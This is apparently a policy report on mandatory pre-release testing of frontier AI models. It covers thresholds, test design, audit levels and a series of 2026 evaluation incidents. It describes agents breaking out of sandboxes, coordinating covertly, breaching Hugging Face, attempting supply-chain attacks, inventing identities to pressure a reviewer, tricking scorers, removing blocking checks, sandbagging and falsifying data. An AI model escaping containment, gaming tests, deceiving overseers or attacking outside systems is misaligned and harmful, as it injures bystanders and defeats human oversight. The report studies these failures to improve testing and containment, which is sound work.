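There are good arguments for both lowering and raising a compute threshold. Developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing, which favors lowering it. But the number of models above the threshold also keeps growing. Raising it would reduce the workload but exempt more small, efficient models. A regulator would probably do better to keep the threshold low and improve the quick tests given to models above it.

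It is harder to decide whether an ability should ever stop counting as dangerous. One possible reason to reclassify it is that defences have improved. A hardened target is a system protected by *current* good practice, so an agent that breaks into the browsers of 2026 may fail against those of 2029. If new tests confirm this, later models with the same ability could face lighter duties. But the tests should include the older software that hospitals and power companies still run, because a large attack on those organisations could also be severe.

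Another possible reason to exempt a model is that equally capable models are already free to download. Restricting the new model then prevents little harm, since an attacker can use one of the others. This is a reasonable argument for relaxing limits on access, but a weaker one for dropping the tests. If it were enough to drop them, a single careless open release would exempt every later model of the same ability, and a developer that disliked the tests would have an incentive to make that release. Somebody would also have to establish that the models are equally capable, and two models with the same benchmark score may differ a lot in how often they can complete a whole attack.

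A reasonable compromise would be a shorter test in which the developer compares its new model with the freely available one. The developer would need a full review only if the new model did better or the result was unclear. Companies already make similar comparisons, but they use reference models they have judged safe, with or without safeguards. Being freely available doesn't make a dangerous model any safer, so a pass would mean only that the new model adds little to the existing danger.

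Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the thresholds through secondary legislation, without a new Act. According to LexisNexis, the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities in February 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. At the end of July, the threshold in force was still 10²⁵.

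A legislature would probably be even slower to update a threshold, while a developer that sets its own can change it when it becomes inconvenient. It makes sense for the legislature to decide how much harm counts as severe, which is a question of values, and for a regulator with technical staff to adjust the numbers. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so a new compute threshold should apply only to runs that start after it is announced.

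Adding a model to the class can be urgent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Removing a model should require new test results, because missing a danger does more harm than running an unnecessary test.

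## What a demanding test consists of and what it can miss

A rule that puts a model in the highest-risk class also has to define the test the model must undergo. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully claim to have done "pre-release testing" whether an engineer ran a benchmark over a weekend or an outside team spent months inside the company with the power to delay the release.

### How strict a testing duty is

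How strict a testing duty is depends on who does the testing, what access they get, how much time and effort they spend, what they examine, and what happens after a bad result. A duty can be strict in some of these respects and lax in others. Developers have the best access to their own models but also the most to lose from a bad result. Outside testers have less reason to be lenient but may see only the model's answers.

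The table runs from the weakest duty to the strongest.

| Duty | Who tests | Access and time | What they examine | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished self-test | Developer | Full access, for as long as it likes | Whatever it chooses | Developer decides, and outsiders never know |
| Published self-test | Developer | Full access, for as long as it likes | Whatever it chooses | Developer decides, under public pressure |
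| Invited outside test | Outside group | Ordinary queries, often for days | The nearly finished model | Developer decides |
| Embedded assessment | Outside staff working inside the company | Selected internal models and records, for weeks or months | Training, internal use and safeguards | Developer decides, and the assessors publish a report |
| Required independent test | Independent body | Access the developer can't refuse, for as long as the test needs | The model without safeguards, and the safeguards | No release until an outside authority is satisfied |

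Under the duties in the first four rows, the developer can release the model whatever the testers find. Better access and more time make testers more likely to find a danger, but only the last duty prevents the developer from ignoring it.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send the model queries and read its responses, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is complete and lets testers retrain the model.

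Outside testers have mostly had only a few days of black-box access. AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for covert misbehaviour, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think white-box access might be appropriate when a model is much more capable than earlier ones or when its release depends on the result. A compulsory test for the highest-risk class would usually meet both conditions.

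### Stating the harm and removing the safeguards

Testers need a claim that their results could disprove. One hypothetical claim is that a person without expert skills could not use the model to get from the public internet to control of a well-defended company network for less than $10,000 in computing costs. This claim specifies the target, budget and user. If testers only ask whether the model is "good at hacking", they can choose easy or hard tasks depending on the answer they want.

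The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways of testing a claim about severe harm. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can supply one skill that experts think an attacker would lack, such as the practical laboratory skill needed to make a biological weapon. If it can't, the developer concludes that the attack would still fail. That conclusion depends on the experts having chosen the right bottleneck. In a threat simulation, the model, or a person using it, attempts a large part of the attack from start to finish.

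Simulations cost more, but they are the better choice for the highest-risk class wherever testers can run them safely. In Irregular's tests, experts' judgments of what is difficult for people were a poor match for Astra's results, so their judgments about which obstacle will stop a model may also be wrong.

The testers also need a version of the model that will attempt the task, because a refusal can be mistaken for an inability. Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta described as "without guardrails" in its cybersecurity tests kept refusing. Anthropic used what it called a "low-refusal" version of Claude but did not make clear how often it refused. Testers should publish the number of refusals and keep adjusting the model until that number is close to zero.

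A fully compliant copy is also the most dangerous version of the model to have in circulation. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a real cyberattack, and even an honest one could cause an accident. They suggest temporary accounts, records of everything the testers do, and dividing duties among different people. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that also prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests, since a developer that sees the tasks can train its next model on them.

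### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation is probably the most common reason a test misses an ability, and it can happen without anyone cheating. Testers may give the model clumsy tools or stop too early. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of the successes as failures.

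The testing budget should at least match what a serious attacker would spend. Testers can repeat a task with several budgets and compare the success rates. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, they have found only a minimum success rate and don't know how much higher it would go with a larger budget.

Deeper access makes some of this work more efficient. Suppose a model gives the correct command with a probability of 1%. A tester who samples 50 answers has about a 60% chance of never seeing it (0.99⁵⁰), while one with grey-box access can read the probability directly. This works less well for a whole attack than for short answers, because a model can complete an attack in many ways. Retraining is more useful for long tasks. An attacker who steals the weights can retrain the model for hacking, so a tester who isn't allowed to retrain it is testing a weaker version than the attacker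 would have.

Retraining may also help detect a model that underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that already has a skill might show it after a little training on successful examples, much sooner than if it had to learn the skill from nothing. Testers can also look for inconsistent results, such as excellent programming alongside failure at simple exploits. Neither check is conclusive, because a model can lack ability in one kind of task without sandbagging.

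Testers can also look for sandbagging by reading a model's reasoning, but this method may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The most demanding tests should therefore also examine what happens inside the model. Brundage and colleagues include such examination at their second level of auditing and above.

### New tasks and realistic targets

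A model may have seen published tasks in training. Astra, for example, had probably seen some of the browser flaws in ExploitBench. Unpublished tasks reduce this problem, although a new task can still closely resemble an old one. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends phrasing the same request in several ways, to check that a result doesn't depend on the wording. In a hacking test, the equivalent would be changing the network's layout between runs.

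Tasks can also become too easy, as AISI found when a model solved Zero Energy the first time it used the range. A perfect score on a hard test is still good evidence of danger, but it can't show whether the next model is more dangerous, so a testing body would have to start building a harder range before any model solved the current one.

Testers also have to find out how the model succeeded. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI checked had cheated on cyber tasks. Most of them would not admit it when asked, so asking the model is a poor check. Testers have to read the record of what it did, which can be very long when a run lasts two days.

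Realism matters because models increasingly recognise tests. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) reports that OpenAI sees this ability grow with each generation. Stronger models more easily notice made-up data, inconsistent replies from a simulated tool, or an obstacle that seems designed to provoke them. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

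A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that a model will behave well during a test and badly afterwards. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested.

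Hsu and Arnesen think the models' guesses about the purpose of the test mattered more than whether they recognized it as a test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, and it may have treated a genuine warning as a trick. The test and real cases matched only roughly, and the study covered only six models, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

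The study measured behaviour, but a model's interpretation of its task could also distort a test of ability. The model may hold back if it thinks a hacking task is a test of restraint, or try harder than usual if it thinks the task is a competition. Testers can't correct for the error if they don't know whether it makes the result too high or too low. They can make the target more realistic but not fully realistic, because nobody should let an unrestricted model attack a real hospital as a test.

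### What a series of failures proves

Suppose a model tries to break into a network 10 times and fails every time. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). For *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

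A much lower success rate may be enough for an attacker. At 5%, 20 independent attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). The table shows what an attacker with 20 attempts could still achieve if the model's true rate were at the upper limit.

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
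| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

Ten test runs without a success give almost no assurance against an attacker who can try 20 times. To be 95% confident that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, a tester needs about 58 unsuccessful runs for every attempt the attacker can make (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95). For 20 attempts, that is about 1,170 runs, which would cost about $500,000 at $429 a run, GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

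Even 1,170 failures would be evidence only about that one network, attacked with those tools and instructions. The model might easily find a flaw in another network, or succeed on the first one with better tools. Spreading the runs over many networks and tool sets would reveal more than repeating one set-up, but testers can't try every combination.

Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it doesn't. A single success proves the ability exists, provided that the model didn't cheat and the testers didn't give it the answer. One success in ten runs implies, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 0.5% in that set-up. To show that the ability is absent, testers have to rule out every target, prompt and tool that an attacker might use.

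Testers can take a shortcut with weak models. A model that can't exploit a simple, well-documented flaw even with help almost certainly can't break into a hardened network, so testers don't need a thousand runs to confirm it. The shortcut doesn't work for models that can already do most stages of an attack. A developer can rarely prove that such a model lacks the ability to break in, so the case for releasing it has to rest mainly on its safeguards.

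### Attacking the safeguards

Testers should examine the safeguards separately, using people who are good at getting around them. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had its own staff and outsiders look for jailbreaks. It also retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked. This is worthwhile because a change that blocks one attack can make another work again.

An average refusal rate is a poor measure of how well a model resists a skilled attacker. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests, but one unusual way of phrasing them always works. An ordinary user will probably never find that phrasing, but a specialist might find it in a week and then use it for every later request. A more useful test would measure how many hours skilled attackers need to find a method that works repeatedly, and how long the company takes to notice them.

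In the strictest version of this test, the attackers should know how the safeguards work, because a real attacker might learn this from a former employee. Some should have the same access as approved users, since criminals can steal those users' accounts. The attackers should also try to reach the stored weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can protect its public service well while guarding its weights poorly.

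The model could also try to get around the safeguards, and testing for this requires access to its training and internal use. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the six will study whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether models try it in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

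### Who judges the evidence

After the testing, somebody has to decide whether the results support the original claim. The developer shouldn't decide alone, and the testers may be too attached to their methods to see what they missed. A separate body could ask why the testers stopped when they did, or what happened in the runs they left out.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, which describe how confident an auditor can be. They designed the levels for audits of a whole company, because a test of one model can miss a more dangerous one that the company uses only internally. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

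| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with classifiers on or off | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | At least months | Grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
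| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already do level 1 and could do level 2 within months, given some investment. They were unsure when the two highest levels would be possible and suggested 2027 at the earliest.

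Level 1 is too weak for the highest-risk class because it can miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation brings out. Astra's browser exploit, which took 29 hours and up to 64 helper agents, is arguably an example. A law could reasonably require level 2 now and add one element of level 3, white-box access to the model being tested. The law could not yet rely on auditors to catch a company determined to deceive them.

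The assessments that began at OpenAI in late 2026 show how hard it is to place existing arrangements on this scale. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

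Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, their raw reasoning and some of OpenAI's unpublished tests. Six weeks is typical for level 1, but the access to internal material is closer to level 2. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

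Critics noted that this fell far short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and can freely talk only to approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors may ask to talk to other employees.

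OpenAI employees may know about problems that no document mentions, but Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. OpenAI also can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful, but they mainly help readers see where the evidence is incomplete and don't give Apollo the missing evidence.

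Time is also a constraint. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. The November arrangements allow much more time but focus on how models behave and whether OpenAI would catch misbehaviour. The published terms don't give any assessor the power to stop a release.

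### Repeating the test

A test result applies to the version the testers had. Brundage and colleagues list small changes that can make the result misleading, such as a new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing requests between models. They suggest that auditors use a model's statistical "signature" to confirm that customers get the version that was tested.

A full test after every small change would be impossible. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and little extra information may be enough for a minor update, with deeper access reserved for large gains in ability. But it is hard to tell in advance which updates are minor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model solved Zero Energy in roughly a third of the time. A model shouldn't be exempt because its name suggests a minor update, so every update needs at least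 a quick comparison with the version that passed.

Level 2 audits last at least several months, so a developer releasing models every ten weeks could replace a model before its audit ended. Auditors could avoid starting again each time by doing the slow work, such as reviewing the company's security, separately from the tests of each model. Otherwise lawmakers would have to accept slower releases or weaker tests.

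The first full test also has to come well before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before it uses models like Astra internally. A demanding regime would add a capability test before internal use and repeat it before release and after major changes.

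### False assurance

A passed test could make people less careful. A company might loosen its safeguards because its model passed, and a regulator might stop asking questions. If the test missed something, everyone could be worse off than if no one had tested the model and people had assumed it was dangerous.

Testing can lead to more harm than safeguards alone if developers loosen the safeguards on models that pass. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and strict safeguards prevent harm from nine in ten of those. With safeguards and no testing, 2 models cause harm. If a weak test catches 6 of the 20, and developers withhold those but loosen the safeguards on every model that passes, the other 14 cause harm. Even a test that catches 16 leaves 4 that cause harm, twice as many as with safeguards alone.

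If developers keep the safeguards on models that pass, the numbers fall to 1.4 with the weak test and 0.4 with the strong one. Both are better than safeguards without testing. The objection is therefore a good reason not to let a pass replace safeguards, but it doesn't show that testing itself does harm. It is strongest against a weak test with an official certificate, because the certificate leads people to trust the result more than they should.

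The example assumes we know what share of dangerous models the test catches, but in practice nobody does. Testers can safely treat a result as a minimum estimate of the danger, because a model that fails to break into a hardened network may just have lacked the right tools.

Monitoring and audits can reveal some of what a test misses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for failures. According to Infobae, OpenAI's auditing agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. If monitoring finds a model doing something it failed to do in the test, the test result is wrong and the developer should have to repeat the test.

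## Harm done during testing and before release

The conditions that make a test demanding, such as missing safeguards and very hard tasks, also make it dangerous. In 2026, models working under such conditions attacked real organisations, and in some cases nobody at the test site noticed for days. These events support the objections that pre-release testing can itself do harm and that it can come too late to prevent harm a model does earlier in its development.

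### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing several models on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 July agents began exploiting a flaw in this service to reach the internet, where they found publicly exposed login details of Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July they used these details and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into parts of its infrastructure and copy private code and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

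OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, that about 1,200 of the agents left messages for one another through the package service and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

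On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the cases went back to April and that a malicious software package from the Mythos 5 model ran on 15 systems.

A configuration mistake also led an OpenAI model to break into a real website during a test at Irregular (OpenAI, 2026). The model was told to attack a fictional target and that it had no internet access. It did have access, and the target's invented name was also the address of a real website. The model got in through a basic flaw, apparently taking the site for part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI of related incidents with other companies' models. Meta disclosed one in August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing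 Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), and a Google model reportedly did something similar.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a simulated network attack with seven models in late July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm.

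### Ability, propensity and containment

These incidents had different causes, and a test of ability would have predicted only some of them.

| Incident | How the model reached the internet | Skill it needed | Whether it knew it was breaking the rules | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Broke out through a shared internal service | High, including the use of unknown flaws | Yes, according to the agents' written reasoning | Cyber classifiers off |
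| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Mistake in the set-up | Low | Probably not | Reduced |
| AISI's test | Testers allowed it | Some technical skill, and deception | Unclear | Cyber classifiers off |

Working isolation would have prevented the incident at Irregular, whatever the model's tendencies. At OpenAI, isolation failed because the agents were skilled enough to defeat it. But their skill doesn't explain why they tried, since their assignment was to exploit a specific flaw in one program.

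Impossible tasks are a large part of the explanation. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join in as their tasks got harder and they spent longer reasoning.

OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI's later review found that some agents had earned high scores by using parts of the system that were off limits, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs for the main model in the attack.

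AISI's runs suggest that some models are more prone than others to take unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The real difference could be smaller, because the runs weren't fully independent: one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had also worded some tasks so badly that the agent concluded it could not succeed within the rules. But in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed.

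Removing safeguards also increased the risk. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, giving a model the standard instructions and software customers get could reduce its tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. Testing the model in that form would have been much safer but would not have measured what someone could do with stolen weights.

### Two findings about Astra

After the break-in, OpenAI built a honeypot, a test that offers a model a tempting chance to break the rules. The test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI reports that Sol did so in 56% of tests without production safeguards and that Astra never did. At Astra's launch two days later, OpenAI gave Sol's rate as 48.2% and Astra's as zero.

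AISI ranked the two models in the opposite order, reporting on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on, as the attempt on the open-source project would have done. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra, with cyber classifiers off, and 6.3% for Sol.

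Both results can be true because the honeypot tested whether the model would attack the systems around its task, while AISI's simulation tested whether it would go out and attack someone else's software. OpenAI says it applied lessons from the Hugging Face incident when preparing Astra, so Astra was probably better prepared for a test modelled on that incident than for AISI's simulation.

The wording of the instructions also had a large effect in an earlier round of AISI's simulations, described in Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. When the instructions did not say whether the agent could use the internet, Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they forbade internet use, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Astra may therefore respect nearly all explicit limits but still overstep when none are given.

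A difference in ability may explain some of the gap between Astra and Sol. If AISI's figures count only completed attacks, a model that attempts an attack in 30% of runs and completes a fifth of those attacks would score 6%, while a model that attempts attacks just as often but nearly always completes them would score almost 30%.

Neither result is conclusive. Astra's clean record in the honeypot doesn't rule out a low rate of attempts. In AISI's earlier simulations, Astra often remarked that its surroundings might not be real, and it might behave better if it thought they were real. But Gooding reports AISI's warning that other models have wrongly described a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions in it.

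A model's measured propensity to break rules depends heavily on the test. Sol broke the rules in 3% of AISI's July runs, 6.3% of the later simulations and 56% of OpenAI's honeypot tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat 12.6% of the time in AISI's cyber evaluations. A developer that reports a single figure should also report the temptation, instructions and safeguards in the test.

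AISI's result is probably a better guide than the honeypot to how Astra treats vague instructions, which matters because people rarely list everything an agent must not do when they give it a task. It is a weaker guide to the risk from the public product, which has the classifiers that AISI's test left out.

### Conditions for a dangerous test

If testers remove the protection around a model, the test site has to provide its own. The simplest measure is to block internet access. AISI used to allow access by default in these tests, but now requires its testers to justify it. Blocking access can make a test less realistic, since an attacker's agent could look things up, but a site can provide a stored copy of the pages and tools the task requires.

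Blocking agents' direct access to the internet is not enough if they can reach it through another service, as they did at OpenAI. The company says it now runs high-risk code inside virtual machines, which are isolated simulated computers, and has two independent layers of network controls. It also assumes that an agent may defeat any one of these defences. Before running a new model, a site could test its defences by having an older model try to break out. In March, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out.

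Testers should also check that each task has a legitimate solution and tell the agent what is off limits. The drop from 12% to 0.4% in AISI's simulation suggests that this takes little effort and helps a lot. But if the 0.4% rate held elsewhere, 10,000 runs would still produce about 40 attacks. OpenAI launched more than 10,000 agents in July, so testers still need to isolate agents even when the instructions are clear.

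Somebody also has to watch the run and be willing to stop it. In AISI's July incident, general security monitoring detected unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began, and AISI then ended the runs within about an hour. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detecting an incident afterwards will not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

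OpenAI staff had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. Staff took the service offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents regained internet access through a different flaw.

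OpenAI's new procedure is meant to prevent this. The company now also monitors training and evaluation, and it sends the most severe alerts to staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging, though OpenAI made this judgement already knowing what the monitors had to detect.

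Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI also promised to review how it and outside testers agree on internet access, reduced safeguards and the conditions for stopping. These are sensible things to cover in a contract, but a contract between a developer and a tester protects a third party such as Hugging Face only if somebody enforces it.

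### Testing during training and before internal use

A test required only before release would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never intended to release it, and only a few employees used it, for research.

The behaviour began in ordinary training, before the July evaluation. On 8 May, an agent whose task required files it could not reach tried to get to the internet through the package service and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. That day, agents in an unrelated research run that had some internet access used exposed login details to create a repository on Hugging Face. An internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet use around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warning signs or failed to act on them.

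Tests at set points during training, which Shevlane and colleagues recommended in 2023, could catch this kind of behaviour while it is still developing. The first attempt to break out came 64 days before the breach, so even a developer testing monthly would have run two tests in that time. Some of these tests could be as simple as rereading a sample of the reasoning agents had written during training that month, which is how OpenAI found the rise in out-of-bounds probing in its review. The developer could then delay the next stage of training if the rate of probing was rising.

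OpenAI says it now sets thresholds for intervening during training and runs alignment evaluations throughout a model's life, including on models it uses only internally or to train other models. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

Testing a model's abilities earlier can itself cause harm, since the Hugging Face attack came from that kind of test. Developers can reduce the risk by making the tests realistic in stages. They could start with simulations like AISI's of Astra, in which other models made up the result of every command, so there was nothing real to damage. Once the simulations had shown whether a model tends to overstep, developers could give it real software in a sealed environment, and only then allow a long attack on a realistic network. After a bad result at one stage, they would strengthen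 containment for the next.

Simulations will fail to expose some dangerous models. Gooding reports that Apollo Research, which had three days to test Astra, caught it falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider the low rate substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra so often remarked that it was being tested. A clean result in a simulation is therefore a poor reason to relax containment in later tests.

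### Reporting and investigating accidents

OpenAI learned of the most serious breach partly because the victim had published an account of it. Outside testers reported their incidents faster, but not immediately. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July, and AISI told OpenAI on 3 August about actions it had discovered on 28 July. A reporting rule could require notice to victims and other test sites within hours, and a full explanation by a later deadline.

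The rule should also cover near misses. When agents took over OpenAI's package service in June, they had not yet broken into Hugging Face, so a rule that counted only harm to outsiders might not have applied. OpenAI told the service's maker about the flaw on 6 July. But a warning that agents were looking for ways out through shared services could also have helped other developers, even those with different software.

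Finding the cause takes longer and requires more access. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two groups were not asked to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR thinks independent investigators should look at both, which could take weeks or months, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

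Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right to enter would not need to worry about being invited back.

### Whether the events weaken the case for strict testing

Opponents of compulsory tests can point out that the attack on Hugging Face, the breaches at Anthropic and the incidents at AISI and Irregular all happened during evaluations. Even specialists like AISI and Irregular lost control of what their agents did. A law requiring more tests, at more sites, of models without safeguards would create more opportunities for accidents. If each round of dangerous testing had a 1% chance of harming an outsider, going from 50 rounds a year to 200 would raise the expected number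 of accidents from one every two years to two every year.

The opponent can add that customers may have been in less danger than bystanders to the tests, because OpenAI's checks after the attack on Hugging Face suggest that its production safeguards would have prevented it.

On the other reading, the accidents are a reason to start testing earlier and to regulate the places where it happens. No law made OpenAI run ExploitGym. Developers test dangerous abilities because they need the results, and the events of May show that training can lead to similar behaviour without any such test. With fewer tests, developers would know less about the agents they already run internally, where the production safeguards may be missing.

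The second reading is more convincing, but it doesn't support every kind of strict testing. A law that only required harder tests before release would have the drawback the opponent describes, and it would have missed the model that did the most damage. The law would also need to cover internal models and set conditions for test sites. If those conditions cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.1% per round, 200 rounds a year would cause an average of one accident every five years, compared with one every two years from 50 rounds a year under the old conditions. Nobody knows the real rates, so a regulator would have to collect incident reports before it could tell whether the conditions were working.

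Some of the conditions would be expensive and might limit dangerous testing to a few well-equipped sites. It would cost much less to require that a run be halted after a breakout until somebody understands how it happened. OpenAI's staff knew two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face that agents were misusing the package service, but let the run continue.

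## What laws and bills require now

No law in force in December 2026 requires an AI model to pass an independent test before release. The European Union and California require developers of the largest models to assess the dangers and report what they find. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly outside audits from 2028. The US and British governments test some models before release, but only if the developers agree. Several proposals in Congress would let the federal government stop a release, but none has passed.

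| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who tests | Access | When | Can a bad result stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code. The Commission can run its own evaluation | Commission can demand access, including to source code | Before release and afterwards | Developer decides first. Commission can later have the model restricted or withdrawn |
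| California SB 53 | In force | Developer | Outsiders get what the developer allows | Report due by the day of release | Only if the developer's own published rules say so |
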